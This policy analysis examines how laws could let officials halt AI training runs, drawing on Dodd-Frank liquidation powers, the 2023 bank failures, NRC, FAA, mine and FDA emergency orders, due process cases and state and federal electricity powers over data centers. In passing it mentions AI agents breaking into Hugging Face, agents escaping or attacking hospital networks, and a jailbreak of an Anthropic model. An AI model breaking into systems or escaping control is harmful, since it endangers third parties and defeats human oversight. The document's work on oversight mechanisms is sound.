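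A law can survive even strict scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to teach peaceful dispute resolution to terrorist groups, without proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher think this reasoning would extend to models that help make biological weapons, but that some judges might find loss of control too speculative. They wrote in September 2025, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The government can now cite that incident, although nobody died in it.

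The objection is weakest against an order to stop a training run, because the developer's engineers could still publish and argue about their ideas. It is much stronger against a ban on publishing AI research. Still, in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), a district court stopped a magazine from printing what the magazine presented as the secret of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right.

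Courts also generally expect a licensing system that restricts speech to have clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a judge and a burden of proof on the government. The FRONTIER Act meets much of this, but it lets judges review a provisional order only on constitutional claims. A company that wanted a quick court hearing would therefore have a strong reason to raise First Amendment and due process claims, even if its best argument was that the Secretary had misjudged the model.

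## How standby powers for financial crises work and have been used

When Congress created the Orderly Liquidation Authority in Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, it also had to decide how much court review to allow without making the power too slow to use. The authority lets the government take over a large financial company that is about to fail. During the 2008 financial crisis, officials had to choose between ordinary bankruptcies, which could spread panic, and improvised bailouts. Congress meant the authority to give them a third option, but they have never used it.

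### Three approvals and a day in court

The authority applies to companies whose business is mainly financial, such as the parent company of a bank. It does not apply to insured banks themselves, because the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) already had powers to take over failed ones.

FDIC's *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2024) describes the procedure as needing "three keys". The first is a recommendation by two-thirds of the serving members of the board of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The second is normally a recommendation by two-thirds of the FDIC's board, though the Securities and Exchange Commission takes its place for brokers and the director of the Federal Insurance Office does so for insurers. The recommendations must be in writing and cover eight topics, including why bankruptcy would not work. The Treasury Secretary holds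 the third key. After consulting the president, the Secretary must make seven findings, which U.S. Code's *Systemic risk determination* lists:

1. The company is in default or in danger of default.
2. Its failure under ordinary law would seriously harm US financial stability.
3. No viable private alternative would prevent the default.
4. The effect on creditors, shareholders and others is appropriate, given what the takeover would do for financial stability.
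5. The takeover would avoid or reduce the harm, considering its cost to the Treasury and whether it would encourage risk-taking.
6. A federal regulator has ordered the company to convert any debt that is subject to such an order.
7. The company meets the legal definition of a financial company.

A company is in default or in danger of default if any one of four things is true or likely: it has filed for bankruptcy or soon will, its losses will use up nearly all its capital, its debts exceed its assets, or it cannot pay its bills. Because likelihood is enough, officials can act before the company defaults.

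If the company's directors consent, the Secretary appoints the FDIC as receiver, to take control of the company and settle its debts. If they refuse, the Secretary files a sealed petition with the federal district court in Washington. The judge hears the company's objections in private but may review only the first and last findings, and only to decide whether they are "arbitrary and capricious", meaning lacking reasonable support. Because a leak could start the panic that officials are trying to prevent, anyone who recklessly reveals the case faces up to five years in prison under the U.S. Code.

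If the judge does not rule within 24 hours, the law treats the petition as granted. A judge who rejects the petition must immediately explain why, and the Secretary can correct the petition and refile it. The company has 30 days to appeal, but no court can pause the takeover in the meantime. Congressional leaders must receive an explanation within 24 hours of the FDIC's appointment. The receivership ends after three years unless the FDIC meets the conditions for an extension.

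The FDIC would prefer to take over late on a Friday afternoon, to have the weekend to set up a temporary company to carry on the business. If the directors resisted, the Secretary would have to file by about Thursday afternoon, and the filing would have to stay secret through a full day of trading.

### Objections to the 24-hour review

The main complaint about this review is that the company cannot challenge some of the most important findings, such as whether its failure would hurt anyone else. The U.S. Treasury's *Orderly Liquidation Authority and Bankruptcy Reform* (2018) recommended letting the judge review all seven findings under the same deferential standard. It also suggested that Congress consider either a fuller hearing after the takeover, where the company could ask a court to remove the FDIC, or an appeal where judges would consider the case afresh.

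One argument for a quick review is that frightened creditors may destroy a financial company before a court finishes an ordinary case. The Treasury accepted the need for speed and wanted to keep the authority for extraordinary cases, because it considered the alternatives, financial contagion and improvised bailouts, far worse. Brookings' *Why Dodd-Frank's Orderly Liquidation Authority should be preserved* defends the authority as a backup for times when even an improved bankruptcy process might not keep the financial system stable. The narrow review also offers some protection against abuse, since a healthy company could use its accounts to show that it was in no danger of default.

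A judge could hardly examine seven complicated findings well in one day, so a fuller hearing afterwards seems the better reform. In finance, however, the FDIC may already have sold much of the company by then. A halted AI model would still be on its developer's servers, and the developer could restart it after winning in court. Later review is therefore a better remedy for AI companies than for banks, although it would not bring back customers who had left.

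Dodd-Frank's procedure falls between the FRONTIER Act, under which the halt comes before any court hearing, and Anthropic's leaked draft, under which a court decides first. Congress could require a petition but let the halt take effect automatically if the judge did not rule within 24 hours. This would largely meet the objection that a court might take too long. Even 24 hours would be too long if AI agents were already attacking other computers, so the law would need an exception for that case.

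### What regulators did in March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank were the 16th and 29th largest American banks when they failed in March 2023. Most of their deposits were above the $250,000 insurance limit, and customers rushed to withdraw them. A 1991 law generally requires the FDIC to deal with a failed bank at the least cost to its insurance fund, which would probably have meant losses for uninsured depositors.

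The same law contains a systemic risk exception. It needs the same two-thirds votes of the Federal Reserve and FDIC boards, followed by a decision of the Treasury Secretary in consultation with the president, but no petition to a court. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2023), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, gives the sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday, March 9, evening | The Federal Reserve warns the FDIC that Silicon Valley Bank may fail |
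| Friday, 11:15 a.m. | California closes the bank and appoints the FDIC as receiver |
| Friday, late afternoon | The Federal Reserve tells the FDIC that Signature Bank is overdrawn |
| Saturday | Staff of both agencies start work on recommending the exception |
| Sunday, 1:30 p.m. | The Federal Reserve's board meets to approve the recommendation |
| Sunday, 5:00–5:20 p.m. | The FDIC's board approves it |
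| Sunday, 5:56 p.m. | The Treasury Secretary approves the exception for both banks |
| Sunday, 6:15 p.m. | The three agencies announce that they will protect all depositors |
| Monday | Both banks open under FDIC control, and the Treasury notifies Congress |

The three approvals took less than four and a half hours, which is good evidence that a law can require several bodies to agree and still work quickly. But this was an easy case, since the agencies' leaders had been talking since Thursday and both boards voted unanimously.

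The FDIC first estimated the cost of protecting the uninsured depositors at $19.2 billion. By September 2025 the estimate had fallen to about $16.7 billion, according to Orrick's *FDIC approves interim final rule on collection of special assessment* (2025). The law requires the banking industry to repay such losses, and the FDIC imposed a special assessment on 110 banks that had large uninsured deposits.

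GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025) found that the decision "likely helped prevent further financial instability". Withdrawals from smaller banks slowed the next week and then stabilized. But the Federal Reserve announced an emergency lending program at the same time, and GAO could not separate the program's effects from those of the decision. GAO also warned that banks and depositors may take more risks if they expect another rescue.

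Others doubt that the guarantee was necessary or lawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) warns that officials with broad emergency powers may have "itchy trigger fingers". It notes that two mid-sized banks posed little danger in isolation, and that other banks might have coped with withdrawals on their own. Skinner's *Financial Stability and Bank Agency Discretion* (2025) argues that the guarantee and the lending program together amounted to the kind of broad protection that Congress had tried to ensure only it could authorize.

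### How Congress narrowed the older powers

The lending program relied on section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which allows emergency loans in "unusual and exigent circumstances" if five members of the Federal Reserve's board agree. In 2008 the Federal Reserve used it to help particular companies, including the insurer AIG, but Dodd-Frank ended that practice. The loans must now be part of a program with "broad-based eligibility", cannot go to insolvent borrowers, and need the Treasury Secretary's prior approval, according to Business Law Today's *Revised Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act*. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* says the Federal Reserve's own rule requires at least five eligible borrowers.

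Congress also narrowed the systemic risk exception, which since 2010 has applied only to banks in FDIC receivership. Officials had invoked it five times in 2008 and 2009, twice for programs open to healthy banks and never for a bank that had already failed. A 2026 law requires the failed bank's regulator to report to Congress on how it supervised the bank.

Jerome Powell, then a Federal Reserve governor, argued against limiting section 13(3) further because nobody can predict where the next threat will come from. Jeb Hensarling, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, thought Dodd-Frank had failed to restrain the power. Dodd-Frank's limits did not prevent a fast response to COVID-19 or to the 2023 bank failures, as the Congressional Research Service points out, so Congress can evidently add conditions to an emergency power without making it useless.

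An AI law could not copy the ban on helping a single company, because officials may need to halt a single model. The nearest equivalent would be a published test that applied to every developer. The June order did not include a test of this kind.

### Why nobody has used the liquidation authority

One explanation is that the authority works as a threat. A takeover would impose losses on shareholders and remove the managers responsible for the failure, so both have good reason to avoid one. Dodd-Frank also requires large banking groups to write resolution plans, or "living wills", for how they could fail without harming everyone else. The FDIC reports that the largest groups have simplified their structures, identified businesses they could sell, and set internal triggers for acting early when they get into trouble.

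Zhang (2026), in *Too Scared to Use*, argues that officials in a panic choose methods that have worked before over one that nobody has tried, because they are under pressure from lobbyists and afraid of making things worse. Zhang's evidence is that in the spring of 2023, American regulators ignored Silicon Valley Bank's living will, and Swiss regulators abandoned their plan for the giant bank Credit Suisse and arranged a bailout. Zhang also argues that taking over one company cannot calm a panic about the whole system.

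Silicon Valley Bank is weaker evidence for this than it first appears, because the authority could have reached the bank's parent company but not the bank, which the FDIC took over in the usual way. The law professor Arthur Wilmarth, quoted in American Banker's *FDIC says it can resolve GSIBs. For the market, seeing is believing*, still thinks regulators missed "a perfect opportunity" to try the authority on the parent. Regulators may also have had no good plan to use. Silicon Valley Bank had submitted its living will only three months earlier, and FDIC staff, who were still reviewing it, told GAO that it was not thorough. It listed no potential buyers and gave no details of how the bank would communicate in a crisis. Signature Bank's first plan was not due until June.

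Credit Suisse is better evidence because it was the kind of bank these plans were for, but it is one case under another country's law. No American bank of that size has failed since 2010, so the American record fits either explanation. ABA Banking Journal (2024) reported that Martin Gruenberg, then the FDIC's chairman, accepted that "there will be questions" until the agency has handled such a failure successfully. Levitin is more pessimistic in *Bankruptcy's Lorelei*, expecting bailouts whenever a failure's social costs are politically unacceptable, whatever the law provides.

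Officials may also find it easier to use a power that protects people from losses than one that imposes them. The 2023 guarantee rescued thousands of businesses that had payrolls to meet, whereas a liquidation takes money from investors. An AI halt would impose losses on the developer and its customers, so three agencies might take longer to agree on one than officials took to approve the 2023 guarantee. The June order shows, however, that a single department was willing to impose such losses.

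Zhang proposes extending the authority to somewhat smaller companies, so that regulators can practice where a mistake would do less damage. This advice applies well to AI, because an office with the power to halt AI models would start with no experience of using it. Even the FDIC, which has handled thousands of ordinary bank failures, often by closing a bank on Friday and reopening it on Monday, still hesitates over the largest ones. Congress could require the new office to run regular drills in which developers shut down a model briefly and officials check that it has stopped.

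### Shutdown plans and resident evaluators

The AI equivalent of a living will would be a shutdown plan. The company would list the important customers that depend on a model, name an older model that could replace it, and explain how the company would preserve the weights and prove that it had stopped. For a giant bank, the FDIC plans to put only the parent company into receivership and keep the subsidiaries running. Anthropic did something loosely similar in June when it kept its older models available. Officials would need to test these plans before an emergency, since a plan as thin as Silicon Valley Bank's would help little.

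The evaluators whom Amodei wants to place inside AI companies would resemble bank examiners, whose record suggests that access to a company is not enough to ensure prompt action. Examiners had identified many problems at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank as early as 2018. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco nevertheless rated Silicon Valley Bank as satisfactory until 2022. It began work on an enforcement action that August but had not finished when the bank failed seven months later. The FDIC did not substantially downgrade Signature Bank until the day before it closed. Reg Report's *Delay in taking early action against failed banks in '23* (2024) describes a GAO finding that the Federal Reserve's procedures for escalating concerns may have contributed to the delay. An AI law could give evaluators a deadline for reporting a serious danger and require officials to answer in writing.

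A 1991 system requires bank regulators to act as a bank's capital falls. This trigger also tends to come late, because capital may not fall until long after the bank's problems begin. GAO recommended in 2011 that regulators consider adding triggers based on unsafe practices, but they never did. The AI Kill Switch Act has the same weakness where its triggers are deaths or economic damage.

### What takes the place of insolvency

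Judging whether a bank is in danger of default is partly forecasting, but regulators start from accounts that follow common rules. They can compare the bank's assets with its debts and its cash with withdrawals. They can also watch its share price and the cost of insuring against its default, which reflect the views of investors with money at stake. These measures are imperfect. The value of a bank's bonds, for example, depends on whether it has to sell them before they mature. Still, a judge can review a finding of likely insolvency in a day because the parties mostly agree on how to measure insolvency.

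There is no agreed measure of when an AI model has become too dangerous to run. Officials could base a halt on an incident, which leaves records a judge can examine, but the harm may already have happened. Basing it on a capability would let them act earlier, but on evidence that is easier to dispute. In the June dispute over the jailbreak, a 24-hour hearing would have forced the government and Anthropic to present their evidence, but the judge would have had no accepted standard for deciding between them.

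## Orders that take effect at once in regulated industries

Safety regulators rarely have evidence as orderly as a bank's accounts. Even so, several US agencies can stop a dangerous activity immediately and hold the hearing afterwards. Five of these powers work as follows:

| Power | Legal test | Who decides | When it binds | Review | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) order | Public health, safety or interest requires it, or the violation is willful | The commission or its senior staff | At once, if the order gives reasons | 20 days to demand a hearing | Peach Bottom reactors, March 31, 1987 |
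| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) emergency order | A safety emergency in air commerce requires immediate action | The administrator | At once | 60 days to petition a federal appeals court | Boeing 737 MAX, March 13, 2019 |
| Mine withdrawal order | Imminent danger | A single inspector | At once | 30 days to apply, then a prompt hearing | Cottonwood Mine, Utah, July 12, 1990 |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) trading suspension | The public interest and the protection of investors require it | The commission | At once, for up to ten business days | Petition to the commission | Canadian Javelin shares, November 29, 1973 |
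| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clinical hold | Several grounds, including unreasonable and significant risk to trial subjects | Usually a division director | At once, by telephone if necessary | Decision within 30 days of a complete response | University of Pennsylvania gene-therapy trials, January 2000 |

### Sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

On March 24, 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received a report that operators at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had been sleeping in the control room. An investigator spent the weekend interviewing staff. NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) records that on March 31 the agency ordered the plant to shut down its one running reactor within 36 hours. The interviews had established an immediate safety concern, according to a letter of thanks from Victor Stello, the official who issued the order.

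No reactor had malfunctioned, and the NRC did not have to predict an accident. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* quotes Stello as writing that the agency "lacks reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely. A regulator can easily meet this standard because a nuclear operator has to keep showing that it deserves its license. AI developers need no license, so officials could not use the same standard against them.

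The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 2.202 Orders* sets out how a company can object to an order that takes effect at once. The company can demand a full hearing, and can ask a hearing officer to lift the order's immediate effect by arguing that it rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff have five days to respond and must persuade the officer that they have adequate evidence. The officer cannot suspend the order in the meantime. Even if the officer rules for the company, the order stays in force until the commissioners decide otherwise.

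The rule requires the full hearing to be conducted "expeditiously" but sets no deadline. NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) describes a January 2006 order that barred David Geisen, a former employee of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, from nuclear work for five years. A licensing board ruled in Geisen's favor in 2009, and the commissioners upheld that decision in 2010, when the ban had nearly run out. A criminal case against Geisen caused part of the delay, but a wait that long would make a developer's planned model obsolete even if the developer won.

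Peach Bottom stayed closed for two years. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reports that the NRC's commissioners voted 3–0 to let it reopen. GAO's *NRC's Restart Actions Appear Reasonable But Criteria Needed* found that the agency had no criteria for what it or the company should do after a shutdown. The NRC had to work out the steps, including inspections, independent reviews and public meetings, as it went. An AI law could avoid some of this delay by requiring each halt order to state the conditions for lifting it.

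### The two crashes of the 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later the FAA warned in an emergency directive that false readings from a sensor could force the plane into a dive and possibly a crash, Business Jet Traveler reported. The agency told pilots how to respond but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. That winter the FAA estimated in an internal analysis that the design could cause about fifteen more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it. A House committee released the analysis a year later.

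Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the MAX the next day. The European Union's regulator, EASA, suspended MAX flights from the evening of March 12, and its *Suspension of Flight Operations* (2019) acknowledged that investigators did not yet know the exact causes. Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) notes that dozens of countries acted while the FAA was still reaffirming that the plane was safe.

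The FAA changed its position on March 13. Its order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), cites new evidence from the wreckage about how the aircraft was configured just after takeoff, and better satellite data on its flight path. Together these showed "some similarities" between the crashes that made a shared cause possible. The agency wanted physical evidence of a link before it acted, though not proof, whereas the Europeans acted without knowing the cause.

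It is hard to tell how much the evidence mattered compared with the pressure on the FAA. Boeing recommended a grounding the same day, most other major regulators had already acted, and President Trump announced the decision himself (Reints, 2019, *Trump Grounds All U.S. Boeing 737 Max Planes*). I think the new data probably determined the timing, but even without the data, the FAA would have struggled to delay a grounding much longer.

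The harmful delay was the four months between the two MAX crashes, when the FAA knew about a dangerous failure and relied on pilots to handle it. No MAX crashed during the three days when the FAA lagged behind other regulators. The FAA had the legal power to ground the plane earlier, as it had grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013 over battery fires that killed nobody. The choice was harder than it looks in hindsight, because one crash can have many causes and the FAA had some reason to think its warning would work. But an agency that expects more fatal crashes without a fix should at least set a deadline for the fix and decide what it will do if the deadline is missed.

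Officials regulating AI would often face the same choice between a halt and a temporary safeguard. After the June jailbreak, Anthropic trained a classifier to block the technique, much as the FAA told pilots how to counter a dive. If officials accept a temporary safeguard, they should write down how well it has to work and who will check.

The grounding of the 737 MAX had no expiry date and lasted twenty months. The FAA then replaced it with a directive requiring specific corrections to each aircraft, according to the agency's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020). Airlines also had to retrain pilots and complete maintenance before carrying passengers again.

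### Mines, drug trials and shares

Mine inspectors can act faster than either agency because one person on the spot decides. The U.S. Code requires the inspector to sign a written order that describes the danger in detail. An inspector issued such an order at the Cottonwood Mine in Utah on July 12, 1990, because drivers of certain diesel scoops could not see well enough. A judge at the mine-safety review commission, FMSHRC, began hearing the company's challenge a week later, but the full commission did not decide the case until October 1991 (FMSHRC, *Secretary of Labor v. Utah Power & Light Company*, 1991).

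In another case from that year, an inspector withdrew miners because methane had passed 1.5 percent, the level at which a safety rule required it. The inspector testified that this concentration was not in itself an imminent danger (FMSHRC, 1991). The judge agreed, partly because the inspector and the mine superintendent were unlikely to have walked some 1,400 feet up the tunnel if they had thought it was. A numerical limit spares an inspector from judging the danger, but it will sometimes force miners out of a mine that is safe. An AI law that required a halt at a particular test score would likewise spare regulators that judgment, but it would sometimes halt development that is safe.

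Clinical holds are the closest of the five orders to a halt on training because they apply to an unfinished product whose risks nobody fully knows. Under the FDA's *IND Application Procedures*, the agency tries to resolve a problem with the company before imposing a hold, unless patients face immediate and serious risk. It must explain a hold in writing within 30 days. New patients may not receive the drug, and existing ones generally stop taking it unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety.

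The FDA can also impose a hold without showing that a drug is dangerous, if the company has not supplied enough information to assess the risk or if there is credible evidence that a researcher has seriously broken the rules, as separate FDA guidance explains. In January 2000 it stopped all gene-therapy trials at a University of Pennsylvania institute after finding violations in a trial in which a patient, Jesse Gelsinger, had died four months earlier. A similar rule for AI would let officials pause a training run if the developer refused to share its safety tests. Without such a rule, a developer could avoid a halt by not looking for dangerous abilities.

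An agency can get around a short time limit by renewing its orders, as the SEC once did. In November 1973 it suspended trading in Canadian Javelin, a mining company it suspected of issuing misleading press releases. The law limited each suspension to ten days, but the SEC issued one after another for more than a year. In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not keep renewing a suspension without new circumstances. The FRONTIER Act's ban on repeat provisional orders would prevent such renewals from the start.

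### Why the Constitution allows a halt before a hearing

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take property without due process of law, which ordinarily means some kind of hearing first. Justice Lewis Powell set out the general test for exceptions in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about a man who lost his disability benefits before he could get a hearing. Judges weigh three things:

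- how much the decision hurts the person or company
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much extra safeguards would help
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards

The Supreme Court held that a hearing after disability benefits were cut off was enough, even though claimants typically waited more than a year for a final decision. Disability decisions relied mostly on standard medical reports, and a worker who won would receive the withheld benefits.

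Neither reason helps the government much in an AI case. Tests of dangerous abilities are far less standardized than X-rays, and none of the proposed halt powers provides for paying a developer for lost weeks. But the government's interest is much stronger than in a benefits case, where only money is at stake, because an AI disaster could kill people. On balance, the government could probably order a halt before a hearing, as long as the hearing follows quickly.

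The closest precedent is *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981). In 1972 a coal-waste dam collapsed at Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, killing 124 people, and Congress later let federal inspectors immediately stop surface mining that endangered the public or threatened serious environmental harm. Coal companies objected that this test was subjective, and a district court agreed after finding that three orders against one company had been overturned on appeal.

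The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law. It said that protecting public health and safety justifies acting before a hearing, and that the statute was specific enough to limit mistakes. For example, a danger to the public counted as imminent if a rational person would refuse to be exposed to it for the time needed to fix it. The Court also took the three reversals as evidence that the review process worked. Under the law, the Secretary of the Interior had to answer a company's request for temporary relief within five days, and an order expired after 30 days unless officials held a public hearing at or near the mine.

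The FRONTIER Act has similar safeguards. A company could more easily challenge the Kill Switch draft as open to arbitrary use by officials, because its orders never expire and its definition of loss of control is vaguer than the mining law's standard of imminent danger.

In a footnote, the Court left open whether a pattern of abuse would change the result. Such a pattern is hard to detect without good records, and published error rates for emergency stop orders are scarce. A single rate can also mislead, as the figures in *Mathews* show. Critics of the disability system pointed out that 58.6 percent of one group of appealed decisions were reversed. The rate across all terminations was 12.2 percent, or 3.3 percent excluding mistakes that officials corrected at an early stage. An AI office would issue so few orders that any percentage would mean little. It could instead publish each order with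 the evidence behind it and the results of later testing, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

### An order to suspend a training run

If Congress passed a law like section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, officials could base an order on the FAA's. In outline, it might read:

> The Secretary of Commerce finds that the training run identified below presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary relies on the tests and incidents listed below, with the date, result and main uncertainty of each. The developer must stop changing the model's weights within two hours. It may first save the current weights, and it must keep them and all training records secure. This order covers pre-training, post-training and any new run that starts from these weights, at any site, but not the developer's other models. The developer may run the saved model only in isolation, with the Secretary's written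 permission, to test it or develop a fix. Within four hours, the developer must confirm that the run has stopped and let inspectors check the chips and records. This order expires in 45 days, or earlier if the model passes the tests listed in the appendix and the Secretary lifts it. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order. Each day of violation carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million.

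The second clause follows the FAA's decision to let planes already in the air continue to their next planned landing. Saving the weights similarly lets engineers stop without destroying months of work, but it also preserves the dangerous model, which could then be stolen. The fourth clause resembles the special permits that let airlines fly grounded planes without passengers for repairs and tests.

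The fifth clause would be the hardest to write. The FAA had two crashes to compare, while an AI official might have only one alarming test of an unfinished model. The official would also have to know that the training run existed and where its chips were. Every airliner has a registration number, but there is no general federal registry of training runs.

### What a law could build in advance

Congress could create that registry without requiring a license. Developers would report large training runs before starting them, name someone who could stop each run at any hour, and say where the computing takes place. A registry would not give officials the NRC's power to act whenever they lack reasonable assurance of safety, because that power depends on licensing.

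A standby law could also fund resident inspectors and give them access to test results. The NRC has kept inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s, yet operators at Peach Bottom slept on duty for at least five months before the agency acted on a report. Inspectors at AI companies could miss problems too, especially if a company ran its riskiest experiments at night or at another site. The law should protect employees who report dangers and require someone to investigate quickly, as the NRC did after it received the Peach Bottom report.

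Technical standards are harder to create by statute. Congress can order an agency to write them by a deadline, but it cannot make researchers agree on which test results predict a disaster. Early standards could cover what engineers already know how to check, such as whether a shutdown works, whether the model's weights are secure and whether a test environment is cut off from the internet. Standards for dangerous abilities would need frequent revision.

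Aviation regulators have decades of incident data, which no law can supply for AI. Congress could start building a record now by requiring developers to report near misses and keep detailed logs in a common format. The FAA saw that two crashes were similar because it had comparable data from both flights. If two companies' agents escaped in similar ways, officials would need comparable logs to notice the similarity.

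## State emergency and electricity powers over data centers

Every training run takes place in data centers, and states have their own emergency laws and some control over electricity. A governor who thought Washington was moving too slowly might try to use these powers to stop AI computation locally. Some governors would have a plausible argument for doing so during a cyberattack. They would have a much weaker argument for stopping a training run, because nearly all the electricity powers are for power shortages.

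### What a governor can declare and order

Virginia and Texas host many data centers. Virginia's *Emergency Services and Disaster Law* counts a "cyber incident" as a disaster, meaning an event on a computer network that actually or imminently jeopardizes computers, data or the infrastructure they control. The governor could easily declare an emergency if AI agents were breaking into hospital computers in Richmond. The case for declaring one would be weaker if the agents were running in Virginia but attacking hospitals in Ohio, because the law refers to an emergency or disaster in some part of Virginia.

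A training run does not attack anything, so the governor would have to rely on the law's general definition of an emergency, which covers any man-made "occurrence, or threat thereof" that may cause substantial harm. That probably includes a training run if tests show that the unfinished model could help someone make a biological weapon.

The governor would then need the power to order a halt. The Code of Virginia allows orders to "control, restrict, allocate or regulate" the use and sale of food, fuel, clothing and other goods, services and resources under emergency programs. Computing is a service, so a halt arguably fits. But a court might decide that a list beginning with food, fuel and clothing covers only the rationing of scarce supplies, much as the Supreme Court read the CDC's power to take "other measures" in light of the statute's listed examples, such as fumigation.

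Even a valid order would be weak. Defying it is a misdemeanor only if the order says so, with a maximum fine of $2,500 and up to a year in jail. The order lapses after 45 days, and the governor cannot issue a similar one for the same emergency unless the legislature has acted in the meantime. A developer could save its work and resume when the order lapsed.

The Texas Government Code's *Emergency Management* chapter defines a disaster as the occurrence or "imminent threat" of widespread or severe harm from any cause, and lists a "cybersecurity event" as an example. A cyberattack in progress would qualify, but a training run would fit this definition less easily than Virginia's because the finished model might be months away. A Texas declaration lasts 30 days, and the governor can renew it repeatedly unless the legislature ends it by law.

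The Texas chapter contains a power to disconnect computer networks from the internet, but only networks that belong to state agencies or use the state's network security services. A developer would argue that legislators considered disconnection and chose not to extend it to private companies. The governor can also control who occupies buildings in a disaster area, but ordering staff out of a data center would not shut down its servers.

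The governor's best option in Texas is to commandeer the data center, since the chapter allows the governor to take or use any private property needed to cope with a disaster. President Truman had no such statute when he seized the steel mills. The state would have to pay compensation. If a court valued use of the site at $2 per chip per hour, 100,000 chips would cost the state about $4.8 million a day. Officials would also need engineers who could shut the site down without damaging it.

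### Cutting the electricity

State utility commissions approve the terms on which power companies serve their customers. Some large customers choose interruptible service, paying less in exchange for letting the utility cut their supply when power is short. Because they agreed to these cuts, they have little ground to complain about them. But the agreement covers only the situations it names, and utilities generally have a duty to serve paying customers without unfair discrimination. So a commission could not easily order a utility to cut off a data center because of the computation it was running.

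Texas went further after a surge of requests from data centers for grid connections. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) covers customers who ask for a new or larger connection at a site that would use more than 75 megawatts, a threshold the state's utility commission may lower. It applies in the region of the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid. The law gives ERCOT three ways to reduce demand:

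- In an energy emergency, after using nearly all the reserves it can buy, ERCOT can have the utility order a large customer to run its backup generators or use less power. This applies to sites whose backup can meet at least half their demand.
- If the shortage gets so bad that utilities must cut customers off to keep the grid from collapsing, they can also cut off large sites connected after 2025. The equipment for doing this must be in place before the site connects. Certain critical industrial and natural gas facilities are exempt.
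- ERCOT can pay customers of at least 75 megawatts to reduce their use, with at least 24 hours' notice.

The second power is the closest thing in state law to a physical off switch for a data center. Utility Dive describes it as mandatory for large, non-critical users. But it applies only during an electricity shortage, so ERCOT could not use S.B. 6 against an AI model, however dangerous, when Texas has enough power.

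The law also covers data centers that want to draw power directly from an existing power plant. ERCOT has 120 days to study such a plan, and the commission then has 60 days to approve it, reject it or attach conditions, such as reducing demand during certain events. According to Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*, a plant that can produce power on demand must replace the full capacity it diverts, or the data center must shut down its load before an expected emergency.

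An AI halt law could borrow the requirement to install the equipment in advance. It could also use the information on backup generators collected under S.B. 6, because officials who want to stop a site need to know whether it can run without the grid.

### Federal emergency orders

The Secretary of Energy has a standby power of this kind under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. The Secretary can use it in an emergency caused by a sudden increase in demand, a shortage of electricity or of facilities to produce and move it, or "other causes". The Department of Energy used this authority in 2025 to keep aging power plants from closing, and began using it on data centers in 2026.

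The first of these orders let ERCOT call on backup generators at data centers and other large sites from January 24 to 27, according to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). Orders followed for PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., and for Duke Energy in the Carolinas. The American Public Power Association (2026) reports that backup generation was used in February, when the department issued three orders for Florida during unusually cold weather.

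PJM asked for another order on May 17, when it expected less than 5,800 megawatts of reserves during a heat wave. The Secretary of Energy issued *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026) the next day. The order let PJM direct data centers to run their backup generators as a last resort before cutting off other customers, and it exempted generators serving places such as hospitals and emergency call centers. The order expired after three days. The Energy Mag's *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave* (2026) describes a similar order for June 30 to July 3.

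These orders are good evidence that officials can act within a day when a grid operator brings them a measurable shortage. They are poor precedents for an AI halt because they were meant to free up grid power while the data centers kept running. The section lets the Secretary require the generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity. An order to stop using electricity is none of these, even if a Secretary could argue that a dangerous model is one of the "other causes" of an emergency.

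### What happens when a site loses the grid

Suppose a data center in Texas uses 300 megawatts and has gas turbines that can supply 200. A company is using it to train a new model and to answer customers' questions with an older one. During a grid emergency, its utility disconnects it.

Batteries keep the servers running until the turbines take over. The company has to cut its power use by a third, but it chooses what to switch off. If the training run and its cooling need 180 megawatts, the company can continue training at full speed and send most customers' questions to data centers in other states. The order would reduce demand on the grid, as intended, without slowing training, the more worrying activity. To stop the training run, officials would need a separate power over the turbines. An environmental agency might be able to shut the turbines down for breaking pollution limits, but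 not because of concerns about the model.

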